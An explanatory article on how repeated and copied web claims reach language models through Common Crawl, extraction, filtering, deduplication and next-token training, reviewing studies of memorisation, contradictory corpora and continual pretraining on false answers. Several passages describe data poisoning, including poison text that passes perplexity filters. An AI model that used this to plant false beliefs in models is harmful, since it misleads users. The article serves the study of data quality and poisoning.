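# How repeated, copied and circular claims on the web affect what language models learn

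## How a claim on a web page reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It acquires most of its factual content in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Much of the training text comes from the web, where the same claim often appears on many pages because one author copied another.

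Such repetition differs from corroboration. Reports corroborate a claim when they come from independent sources, meaning that none of them derives from another. Forty copies of one report on different sites still count as one source.

Data pollution is false, copied or low-quality text in a training corpus, whether or not anyone meant it to reach a model. Data poisoning is a narrower term for placing text in a corpus to change what a model does. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used a detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Pages written with AI aren't necessarily false,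 but AI lets people reword somebody else's report with very little effort.

An invented example shows how a claim travels from a web page to a language model. A news site reports that a town's bridge opened in 1931, when it actually opened in 1913. Forty pages carry the false report, 31 word for word and nine reworded. Ten other pages, whose authors each worked from their own evidence, give 1913.

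### Crawling and Common Crawl

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links. The nonprofit Common Crawl runs one and publishes the results as a free public archive. Its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion pages at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The crawler ranks addresses by harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl describes as a measure of how close a site is to the structural core of the web. The false report about the bridge is therefore more likely to enter the archive from a site that many others link to than from an obscure one.

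Common Crawl's archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) stressed. Sites with paywalls or logins are probably scarce in it, and many publishers refuse the crawler access. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) names the BBC, the Financial Times and Reuters among those on Common Crawl's opt-out registry. A crawl can therefore miss a careful newspaper's article but include a free site's paraphrase of it.

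Historically, most of what language models learn has passed through one archive, Common Crawl. It supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the Mozilla study. The Mozilla study found that at least 64% of 47 models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive.

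The evidence for more recent models is patchier. Common Crawl supplied most of the pretraining corpus for the openly documented model in *Olmo 3* (2025), and according to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*, Microsoft used the archive in 2026 alongside its own crawler. Common Crawl has estimated that it supplies 70% to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. However, it has an interest in a high number, and outsiders can hardly check the estimate because, as Baack reports, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all run private crawlers.

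### Extraction and filtering

A crawler brings back HTML, the code from which a browser builds a page. Before any later step, software called an extractor has to separate the article from menus, scripts and formatting. *AICC* (2025) describes this stage as comparatively neglected. For *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), researchers ran three common extractors on the same Common Crawl pages, then applied the same filters and deduplication to each result. Of the pages that came through, 61% did so with only one of the extractors, according to The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*. Whether a page about the bridge reaches a model can therefore depend on the choice of extractor, which has nothing to do with the page's accuracy.

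A page's design can also keep its text out of a crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl from April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media. Common Crawl had visited many of the network's sites, but their pages load the article text through JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. The auditors found no article text in the crawled pages they checked.

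Developers then filter the pages. The usual methods, according to Baack, are to keep pages in the languages they want, drop pages that contain words from a blocklist, apply simple rules such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and train a classifier to keep pages that resemble a reference collection such as Wikipedia. None of these methods checks whether a statement is true.

Some filters also use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and discard pages that score too high. This works against crude poisoning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested crawler tarpits, which are sites that feed crawlers machine-made gibberish. Their median perplexity roughly doubled once an extractor had removed the highly predictable HTML tags, which put them above the filter's cutoff. Text from a different project, Poison Fountain, needs no extraction and was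 more predictable than FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, under two larger models. A perplexity cutoff does not catch such text, and an ordinary, grammatical news item with the wrong year for a bridge would pass just as easily.

### What deduplication removes

Deduplication is the removal of identical or nearly identical texts from a corpus before training. The procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is typical and has three stages:

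1. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each document's content. Identical documents have identical fingerprints, and only one of them stays.
2. It cuts every remaining document into overlapping runs of tokens and condenses these into a compact signature by a method called MinHash. Documents that share many runs tend to get similar signatures, so the software can group likely duplicates without comparing every possible pair.
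3. Within those groups it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one document into the other. If the count, relative to length, is small enough, it removes the lower-ranked document of the pair.

For *Olmo 3*, developers started with 252.6 billion documents and reduced the number with simple filtering rules. They then removed exact copies and near-copies, and in a further pass removed long strings that recur across otherwise different pages.

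All of these methods compare wording. They catch a news item that thirty sites reprint under different headers and footers. They can miss a version that a person or chatbot has rewritten, because it makes the same claim but shares few sequences of tokens with the original. Of the forty false pages about the bridge, the methods reduce the 31 identical ones to one, but the nine reworded ones may all remain. The ten true pages also remain, because each author wrote a different text.

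When duplicates are removed from a corpus, the *Beam* procedure ranks the copies by source priority and quality, while *Olmo 3* keeps the one with the most recent crawl date. Neither rule is based on which copy came first, so a corpus can lose the page where a claim began and keep a later copy.

The number of copies of a page left after deduplication can differ from the number of times a model trains on it. The *Olmo 3* developers removed duplicates partly so that they could then repeat high-quality pages on purpose. GPT-3's developers also weighted their sources. Search Engine Journal's *Which Data Sources Should You Care About For AI Search?* reports that Common Crawl made up over 80% of the tokens but only about 60% of the mixture sampled in training. A model can therefore train on a false claim several times if the page containing it scores well for quality.

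### Next-token prediction and the frequencies of a corpus

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is near zero when the probability is close to 1 and very large when it is close to 0. Pretraining minimises the average penalty over the corpus, which is called the cross-entropy.

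Suppose that every page about the bridge contains the words "the bridge opened in", followed by either 1931 or 1913, and treat each year as one token. Let *p* be the share of pages with 1931 and *q* the probability that the model gives to 1931. The cross-entropy at that point is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p. A model therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing the frequencies of its corpus. If forty pages give the false year and ten give the true one, *p* is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when the model assigns the false year a probability of 0.8.

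At q = 0.8 the loss is about 0.50. The forty pages amount to one source beside ten independent ones, so a model that counted sources instead of pages would give 1931 a probability of 1 in 11. That answer is better founded, but its loss on this corpus would be about 1.94, nearly four times as high, so training would push the model away from it.

| Pages in the corpus | 1931 (false) | 1913 (true) | Probability of 1931 |
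|---|---|---|---|
| As crawled | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| After removal of 30 exact copies | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| One page per independent source | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |

In this example, deduplication closes somewhat less than half of the gap between page count and source count, and the nine rewritten copies account for the rest. The false claim's share also rises when pages stating the true claim are missing from the crawl. If six of the ten independent pages belong to newspapers that block the crawler, the false claim appears on 10 of the 14 pages left after deduplication, a share of 0.71.

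*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument for the link between cross-entropy and corpus frequencies. Suppose a model's total probability for all the texts it assigns more than some threshold probability differs from those texts' share of the training distribution. Scaling their probabilities up or down would then lower the loss. So when the loss is at a minimum, the two must match, at least if the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment. This match is called calibration, and OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show it clearly after pretraining and much less clearly after reinforcement learning. One consequence, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out", is that a model fresh from pretraining may replicate errors in its corpus.

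Still, q = p is an idealisation. The calibration argument covers large groups of texts and does not guarantee a match on any single question. Real pages phrase the same fact in many ways, and a model with limited capacity has to generalise across them. Models also learn true facts through repetition, and may barely learn rare ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday questions, whereas large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

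The way software chooses an answer from the probabilities can distort the result further. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes how errors build up as models generate longer texts. Developers usually respond by cutting off improbable continuations, which improves quality but reduces diversity. At the extreme, if 1931 has a probability of 0.8, a system that always picks the most probable token will answer 1931 every time. Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, can also change the probabilities. Experiments with corpora whose contents the experimenters control can test how closely actual models follow the page count.

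### Retrieval, and what an audit of a chatbot can show

A claim can also reach an answer without any training or change to the model's weights. In retrieval, software searches the web when a user asks a question and adds text from the results to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text. Google's Gemini can use Google Search for this, and Microsoft's Copilot can use Bing. Search Engine Journal lists both separately from Common Crawl, which it classes as a historical source for pretraining.

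When a chatbot searches the web, one false page is enough to produce a wrong answer. If a search for the bridge puts the false report at the top, the chatbot may answer 1931 even though its weights make 1913 more likely, and it may answer 1913 the next day when the search engine returns something else. DFRLab points out that an operator can block an offending site at the moment of the search, but it sees no way to fix the weights short of a full retraining. That second claim looks too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some errors of this kind, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

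An auditor who questions a chatbot with web access sees only the finished answers. If the chatbot answers 1931, the auditor cannot tell from that answer whether the model learned the false year in pretraining or read it on a page it received a second earlier. Both can contribute, since the weights influence which search terms the model writes and which of two conflicting pages its answer follows. Links under the answer show that the software fetched those pages, but not that the answer would have been different without them. Comparing two audits a few months apart does not settle the matter either, because the search results will have changed and the company may have replaced the model.

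To tell whether a claim came from pretraining or from search, someone has to run a test, such as asking the same model the same question with search turned off, or running a model with published weights on a computer with no web connection. A claim that first appeared after the training data ends cannot have come from pretraining, but an older claim may have come from either.

### The completion test

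Even with search off, a wrong answer does not show whether the model learned 1931 from the false report or guessed. Investigators who want to know whether a particular text was in the training data therefore often use a completion test, in which they give the model the start of the text and check whether it reproduces the rest. This test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

False positives arise because some text is predictable. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the model completed exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the corpus and trained again. The new model still completed about 40% of them, but only about 1% when the deletion also covered partial matches.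 Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments explained many of the surviving completions, and others were patterns, such as counting sequences, that a model can continue without having been trained on them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exercise with a model of about a billion parameters and found that licences and other boilerplate were typical of the texts it completed. When a claim has many copies, a successful completion therefore suggests that the model was trained on some version of the text, but does not identify the page.

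*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control for text that a model can predict without having memorized it. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after the data ended. When the model had to reproduce 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate from the later passages was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent successes could be due to predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single success behind the lower figure was a passage that had a counterpart in the training data. A long exact match is therefore good evidence of memorization, but a short one is weak evidence.

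The test often misses text that a model trained on, so a failed completion is no evidence that the text was absent from the training data. All 5,000 of the earlier passages were in the training data, but the model reproduced fewer than 1% of them at 50 tokens. *Killer Instinct*, one of the books that Cooper and colleagues examined, was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1, but they found almost no detectable trace of it in the 70-billion-parameter version.

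DFRLab's audit applied the test to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has training data up to December 2023. When given the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The auditors do not describe a control of the kind that Cooper and colleagues recommend, but a long, nearly verbatim continuation of a specific news article is hard to explain by predictability.

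Their negative result is weaker evidence. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages of a site called Reliable Russian News, but the model reproduced none of the material the auditors tried. DFRLab concludes from this that an archived text does not always enter training. That is true in general, since developers filter their data, but the failed test cannot establish that Meta filtered out these pages.

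Reciting a text is also different from asserting what it claims. A model that can continue the false report about the bridge may still answer 1913 when asked for the year. A model may also learn 1931 from nine paraphrases without being able to recite any of them.

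## Training on a corpus that contradicts itself

A model that matches the frequencies of its corpus would not favour a true statement over an equally common false one. Actual models might, for instance because true statements fit together better than false ones. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a strong preference for correct answers when the errors were random. A revised version changed the main measurement, and most of that apparent preference disappeared.

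### One correct and one wrong solution per problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in factoring, equation solving, differentiation and multi-step arithmetic. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The models process text one character at a time, have 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (weights), and train only on this corpus. Krestnikov trained four models of each size from different random starting weights.

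One example is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. The experiments compare two kinds of wrong solution:

- With random errors, the software that writes the corpus changes a step unpredictably, so the answer might come out as 2x + 11. The next problem gets an unrelated mistake.
- With a consistent false rule, every problem of the same type contains the same mistake. If the rule turns a(b + c) into ab + c, the answer here is always 2x + 5.

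Random errors resemble the mistakes of many people who each get a fact wrong in their own way. Errors that follow a consistent rule are more like a copied claim, because each question has only one wrong answer.

### Why the pairwise test misleads

Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a correct and a wrong completion of the same problem. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the correct completion gets the higher probability. A score of 50% is the right baseline only if each problem has a single possible wrong answer.

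Suppose half the solutions in a corpus are correct and the errors take N equally common forms. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct string a probability of 0.5 and each false string 0.5/N. If N = 10, each false string gets 0.05, so the correct string is ten times as probable as any one of them. Pair accuracy, which compares the correct string with a single false one, is then 100%, even though the false strings together are as probable as the correct one.

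The revised paper therefore uses the aggregate share, which compares the correct completion *c* with all the false completions *f* that the error generator could have produced for that problem:

A = P(c) / [P(c) + P(f₁) + P(f₂) + … + P(f_N)]

For the frequency-matching model with N = 10, A = 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. N cancels out, so the measure's null, the value expected from a model with no preference, is 0.5 for any number of forms.

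Each problem in the main corpus has only one wrong solution, but the measure adds up the probabilities of all plausible errors, including those that never appeared. It does so because a model that has not memorized which error belongs to which problem spreads its probability over all of them. If the measure included only the error that appeared, a frequency-matching model that gave 0.5 to the correct solution and split the rest evenly over ten plausible errors would score 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, without preferring the truth.

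### Random errors against a consistent rule

For models trained with random errors, the two measures differ widely:

| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

When all possible errors are counted, only the largest models favor the correct answer, and they exceed the null by 9 points rather than the 37 that pair accuracy suggested. The smaller models' low shares don't show that they favor wrong answers, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics puts probability on wrong answers anyway. In a control for a related experiment, all the training solutions were correct, so the share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

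Krestnikov also built a corpus in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. On this corpus, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million, so the size at which a preference appears depends on the corpus.

The correct answer's share in the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8% when it competed with a consistent false rule. The paper attributes most of the shortfall from 50% to the length of the completions. A string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its characters, so shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. The false rule's solutions are 0.58 characters shorter on average, for example when it gives 2x + 5 instead of 2x + 15. Among problems where both solutions have the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models therefore showed no preference for the truth over a falsehood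 that was equally common and regular.

In one exception, a single consistent error did not do as well as the truth. This was a separate experiment with one false rule, and the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, falling from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Length cannot explain this, because the completions differed by less than a twentieth of a character on average. Imperfect mathematics cannot explain it either, since that lowers the share. Perhaps this false rule was harder to learn than the correct one.

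These shares mostly come from problems that the models had trained on. Krestnikov also tested models on new problems, with a larger corpus of 500,000 texts. With random errors, the share stayed below 50% in models of up to 202 million parameters built like OpenAI's GPT-2. It reached 56.8% and 54.9% in models of 418 and 474 million parameters built like Alibaba's Qwen3. A GPT-2-style model of similar size reached 51.2%, with one of its two runs almost at the null, so the network's design may matter as well as its size. With a consistent rule, the share stayed within about two points of the null throughout. The paper reports a replication at 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, but these models trained for less than half a pass through their corpus.

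The difference also appears when the models write out solutions themselves. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors factored 70.4% of expressions correctly, compared with 38.3% for models trained with the consistent rule. In both cases, half of the solutions in the training data were correct.

### The compression hypothesis

Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to finding the shortest code for a corpus. Krestnikov therefore proposed that training favours whatever compresses best. One set of rules generates all the correct answers, so a model can store them compactly, but it has to store random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is as compact as the correct one, which would explain why training doesn't favour the correct rule over it.

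The idea can be written as the length of an ideal description of the corpus:

Total length = L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z) + L(answers given T₁, T₂ and z)

T₁ stands for the correct rules, T₂ for the false ones, and *z* records which rule produced each solution. If the generator picks one of N false rules at random for each problem, recording that choice takes log₂ N bits per false solution, or about 3.3 bits for ten rules. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a model's preference for the truth grows with the number of false rules.

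The first version of the paper seemed to confirm this, using models with 3.5 million parameters:

| Number of false rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 46.6% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Aggregate share | 47.9% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 38.7% |

But frequency matching alone would raise pair accuracy sharply from one rule to two, because the correct answer keeps its probability of 0.5 while each false one drops to 0.25. The aggregate share, computed later for the same models, didn't rise. Krestnikov has withdrawn the earlier interpretation. The decline in the bottom row probably occurred because such small models are weak at mathematics, since a similar experiment at 86 million parameters gave shares of 51% to 53% however complicated the false system became. The revised paper still presents compression as the motivation for the experiments and a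 possible interpretation of the results, but states that the experiments don't measure it.

A different explanation is that correct answers gain an advantage when a model cannot predict which error will appear. To test this, Krestnikov made each false answer to a multiplication problem the true product plus one of ten fixed numbers, with digits of the problem determining which one. When one digit determined the number, models partly learned the pattern, and the correct answer's share fell below 50%. When two or three digits determined it, models barely learned the pattern, and the share rose back to about 50%.

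This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The corpora with predictable and random errors contained different problems, and the correct answer still had a higher probability than the particular false answer determined by the digits. The low share may only mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer.

### More errors than correct answers

The first version of the paper also reported that models preferred the correct answer in 67% of pairs when nine out of ten solutions in the corpus were wrong. A model can show this preference just by matching frequencies, without any strong resistance to pollution. If the wrong solutions take ten equally common forms, each has a probability of 0.09, while the correct one has 0.10.

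The revised paper repeats the test using the aggregate share, with 86-million-parameter models and two runs per condition. If the models only matched the training frequencies, the correct answer's share would be one third with two random errors for every correct solution, and one fifth with four. Among problems with completions of equal length, the share was 40.9% with two errors and 31.4% with four. These shares are about 8 and 11 points above the training frequencies, but wrong answers still received most of the probability.

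Consistent errors had a much larger effect. The smallest models preferred the correct answer on only 27.8% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 9.6% when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer.

### From mathematics to facts about the world

Correct solutions in mathematics support one another because they share the same rules, which may be why they gained an advantage over random errors. The rules of algebra, for example, determine the answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x. An isolated fact, such as the year a bridge opened, may get no such support because no rule determines it.

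Krestnikov looked for the effect in ordinary prose by replacing names, dates and other entities in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each paragraph had a single consistent false version, pair accuracy was 45.9% to 48.7%, so the models did not prefer the original. When the replacements were random, the results were inconclusive because paragraphs with one altered entity had 2,764 possible false versions on average, and their combined probability far exceeded that of the true one. Even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true version a share of only 1.7% to 5.6%. The experiment therefore leaves open whether models favour isolated facts over scattered errors more than frequency predicts.

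A simpler reason a model can favor the correct answer over scattered errors is that no single error is as common. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated authors about fictional people and places. Each author had a fixed share of the facts right and an independent random error in place of every other fact. With 100 authors who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when the software always chose the most probable answer. When the software instead drew answers at random according to the model's probabilities, accuracy stayed close to that of the individual authors. The model had roughly kept the frequencies of its corpus, so the correct answer was usually the most probable one.

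In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in chess. A model trained on game transcripts sometimes outplayed every player in its training data. They proved that choosing mostly high-probability outputs can produce this effect.

In the bridge example, the forty copied pages gave 1931 a probability of 0.8. If each of them had a different wrong year instead, a frequency-matching model would assign 0.02 to each wrong year and 0.2 to 1913, so its most probable answer would be right. Wrong years get a total probability of 0.8 in both cases, but copying concentrates it on one year.

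Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors do not cancel out. In another experiment, models could still answer well if the simulated authors wrote mostly about subjects they knew. Copying on the web weakens that safeguard because a site can reprint a report on a subject its staff know nothing about.

Real facts are also connected to other facts that might expose an error. For example, a photograph of traffic on the bridge in 1920 rules out 1931 as the year it opened. In the first version of his paper, Krestnikov added observations that contradicted the false rule, such as a prediction of 40 items followed by a count of 50. Pair accuracy stayed near 50%, apparently because the discrepancy was regular enough for the model to learn as another rule. Pair accuracy was higher when the tasks included checks from other areas of mathematics, at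 70.9% in the smallest models and 60.5% in the largest. But the aggregate share is unknown for these models, so the gain may be overstated.

### Which of two conflicting documents a model follows

Properties of a text other than its frequency also affect learning. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two incompatible sets of details, and each set appeared in five wordings of a given style. The researchers then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions of each statement. This is also a pairwise test, but it avoids the problem of split errors because there is only one version on each side.

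The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel-style version in 63.9% of cases, and to the social-media version in 60.7%. It preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%. A false report in good newspaper prose may therefore have an advantage over an accurate forum post, even if a corpus contains equal numbers of each.

Li and colleagues then tested whether such preferences come from agreement with other texts. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added unattributed texts that supported one group more often than the other. For a separate set of people, each group's version appeared only once, with no supporting texts. The model still preferred the version from the group that had received more support on other people, and the preference grew with the imbalance in support. In a related test, supporting the novel-style biographies nine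 times as often as the newspaper-style ones reversed the model's original preference for the newspaper style.

The supporting texts were rewordings of the same invented details, so their agreement added no independent evidence. If pretraining on web text works in the same way, a model could give more weight to a source that many sites copy, even for claims that nobody has copied. That is an extrapolation, because the experiment used further training on synthetic biographies, and Li and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to real data.

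Repetition can also outweigh a source's apparent quality when the claims appear in the prompt, without any training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this pattern.

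There is some direct evidence that real conflicts differ from synthetic ones. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave four language models further training on invented biographies, half of them about people who had two contradictory biographies. They also used a dataset of real-world facts with substituted false answers. In GPT-2 XL, the model they examined most closely, predictions grew more confident through the middle layers after both kinds of training. The model trained on contradictions became less certain only in about the last eight of its 48 layers, as the competing answer gained probability.

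The researchers then copied internal activations from a model trained on one version into a model trained on both, and counted how often the answer switched. In Meta's OPT-2.7B, copying activations at the best layer switched 66.5% of answers about invented people but only 30.3% of those about real-world facts. All four models showed a gap in the same direction. Pham and colleagues attribute it partly to components that specialise in just one of the competing facts. These components were far more common in the conflicts about invented people. Models may therefore separate competing answers more clearly when trained on invented biographies than when trained on real text, and the same may be true of invented mathematics.

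## Repeating a false claim during training

The experiments on contradictory corpora mostly fixed the proportions of true and false statements in advance. On the web, the number of copies of a claim varies enormously, and copies of a false claim can keep appearing after a model has learned the truth. Early research on repetition measured how often models reproduce duplicated text. Later experiments either repeated false statements to trained models and checked their answers, or planted a few documents in a very large corpus.

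### Duplicated text and recitation

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, measured how much duplication remained in four datasets. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of the documents in C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles from the same archive. The developers of both datasets had already tried to remove duplicates, but C4 still contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times.

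News is especially prone to this because many sites run the same article with small changes. The RealNews developers had checked for duplicates by comparing only the first 100 characters of each article, so a reprint with a different opening could remain in the dataset. In another news dataset, Lee and colleagues found two copies of a report that differed only in their first words. One began with the name of a town and the other with "(AP)".

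The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, with and without further deduplication, and had them generate text without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. After one pass through the original C4, 1.9% of the model's output was copied. Two methods of deduplication cut this to 0.19% and 0.14%, and the resulting models predicted most other text at least as well as the original model.

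Deduplication, which deletes repeated passages, could also remove the credit to a source and leave the claim, because a line that credits a source often recurs on many pages. Lee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, examined how the number of copies of a sequence in the training data affects how often a model recites it. In models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, a sequence that occurred ten times came out about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If the models had matched the frequencies in their training data, it would have come out only ten times as often. The models still recited most sequences less often than those frequencies would suggest, and the shortfall was largest for sequences with few copies. These models therefore did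 not reproduce the frequencies of exact wording in their training data.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared two models trained on C4 and found that the one trained on deduplicated text emitted about 20 times less of its training data. However, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested models of the same kind and found that text with at least 408 copies in the original C4 was still significantly easier to extract after deduplication, probably because some near-duplicates had survived.

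These figures all measure whether a model copies exact strings, not whether it gives a false answer. Deduplication can stop a model from reciting the false report about the bridge without stopping it from answering 1931.

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text in general. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. When the sample was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text only about as well as a model half that size.

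Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst case is an intermediate number of repetitions, where the model can memorize the repeated sample but needs much of its capacity to do so. With fewer repetitions, the sample was larger and the model did not memorize it, while with far more, the sample was so small that memorizing it took little capacity. Repetition also harmed some skills more than others. When 3% of tokens were repeats, the model in the worst case performed like one at most 1.15 times smaller on ordinary text, but like one up to three times smaller on a test of copying a paragraph from the prompt.

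This gives developers a reason to remove duplicates whether or not the text is true. But the test measured how well models predict unseen text, so it cannot show whether repeating a falsehood makes a model assert it.

### Measuring an answer preference

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested that more directly in *Layer of Truth*. They applied continual pretraining to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Developers use this method to update a finished model without starting again, by training it further on new text with the same next-token objective. The new text in this study contained false answers to questions, such as tiger instead of cheetah for the fastest-running animal, Marseille instead of Paris for the capital of France, and 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold.

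Each question had one true answer and one plausible false one, which the researchers produced with GPT-5 and checked by hand. The claims appeared in texts written as news items, encyclopedia entries, social media posts, forum posts and academic prose. All the false texts about a question gave the same answer, as copies of a single claim do.

The poison ratio, ρ, is the share of these texts that gave the false answer; the rest gave the true answer to the same questions. The ratio was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0.

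To follow the effect inside the models, the researchers measured an answer preference, the difference between the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the true and the false answer:

ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

For an answer of several tokens, the log-probability is the sum over its tokens:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

A positive value means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and a negative value means the opposite. If a model gives 1913 a probability of 0.2 and 1931 a probability of 0.8, its answer preference about the bridge is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39.

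Churina and colleagues call this preference a belief, but it only compares the true answer with the false one. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.002 and the false one 0.001 has a positive preference, even though it would almost certainly write something else. The sum also puts longer answers at a disadvantage, as in Krestnikov's experiments. The paper states that the formula makes answers of different lengths comparable, but that would require a correction for length. This probably matters little here, since few of the answers had more than one token.

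The researchers therefore also had the models write answers to ten forms of each question, including direct questions, multiple choice and sentences to complete. They counted an answer as ambiguous if it matched neither the true nor the false version.

### How the answers changed

The share of false answers rose steeply with the poison ratio. The last column of the table gives the logit of the true answer's first token minus that of the false answer's first token, averaged over questions, for the 3-billion-parameter model at the end of training. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, so a higher value means the true answer's token was more probable relative to the false one.

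| Share of texts with the false answer | False answers, all model sizes | Mean logit difference in late layers, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had the highest rate, about 64%. A logit difference of −7.3 means the false token is about 1,500 times as probable as the true one.

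The paper's abstract is misleading about the middle of this range. It reports that poisoning at 50% to 100% flipped over 55% of responses, but the results section gives 27% to 33% at a ratio of 50%. Only the two highest ratios produced rates above 55%.

The share of ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35% across the ratios. Churina and colleagues conclude that repetition replaces one answer with another instead of making the model less certain. However, some of the ambiguous answers had nothing to do with the false texts. In the paper's appendix, a model that had not yet received the new training denied that a puck is the rubber object used in hockey, and picked "hockey stick" in the multiple-choice version. A few of the false answers at the 10% ratio may also predate the training.

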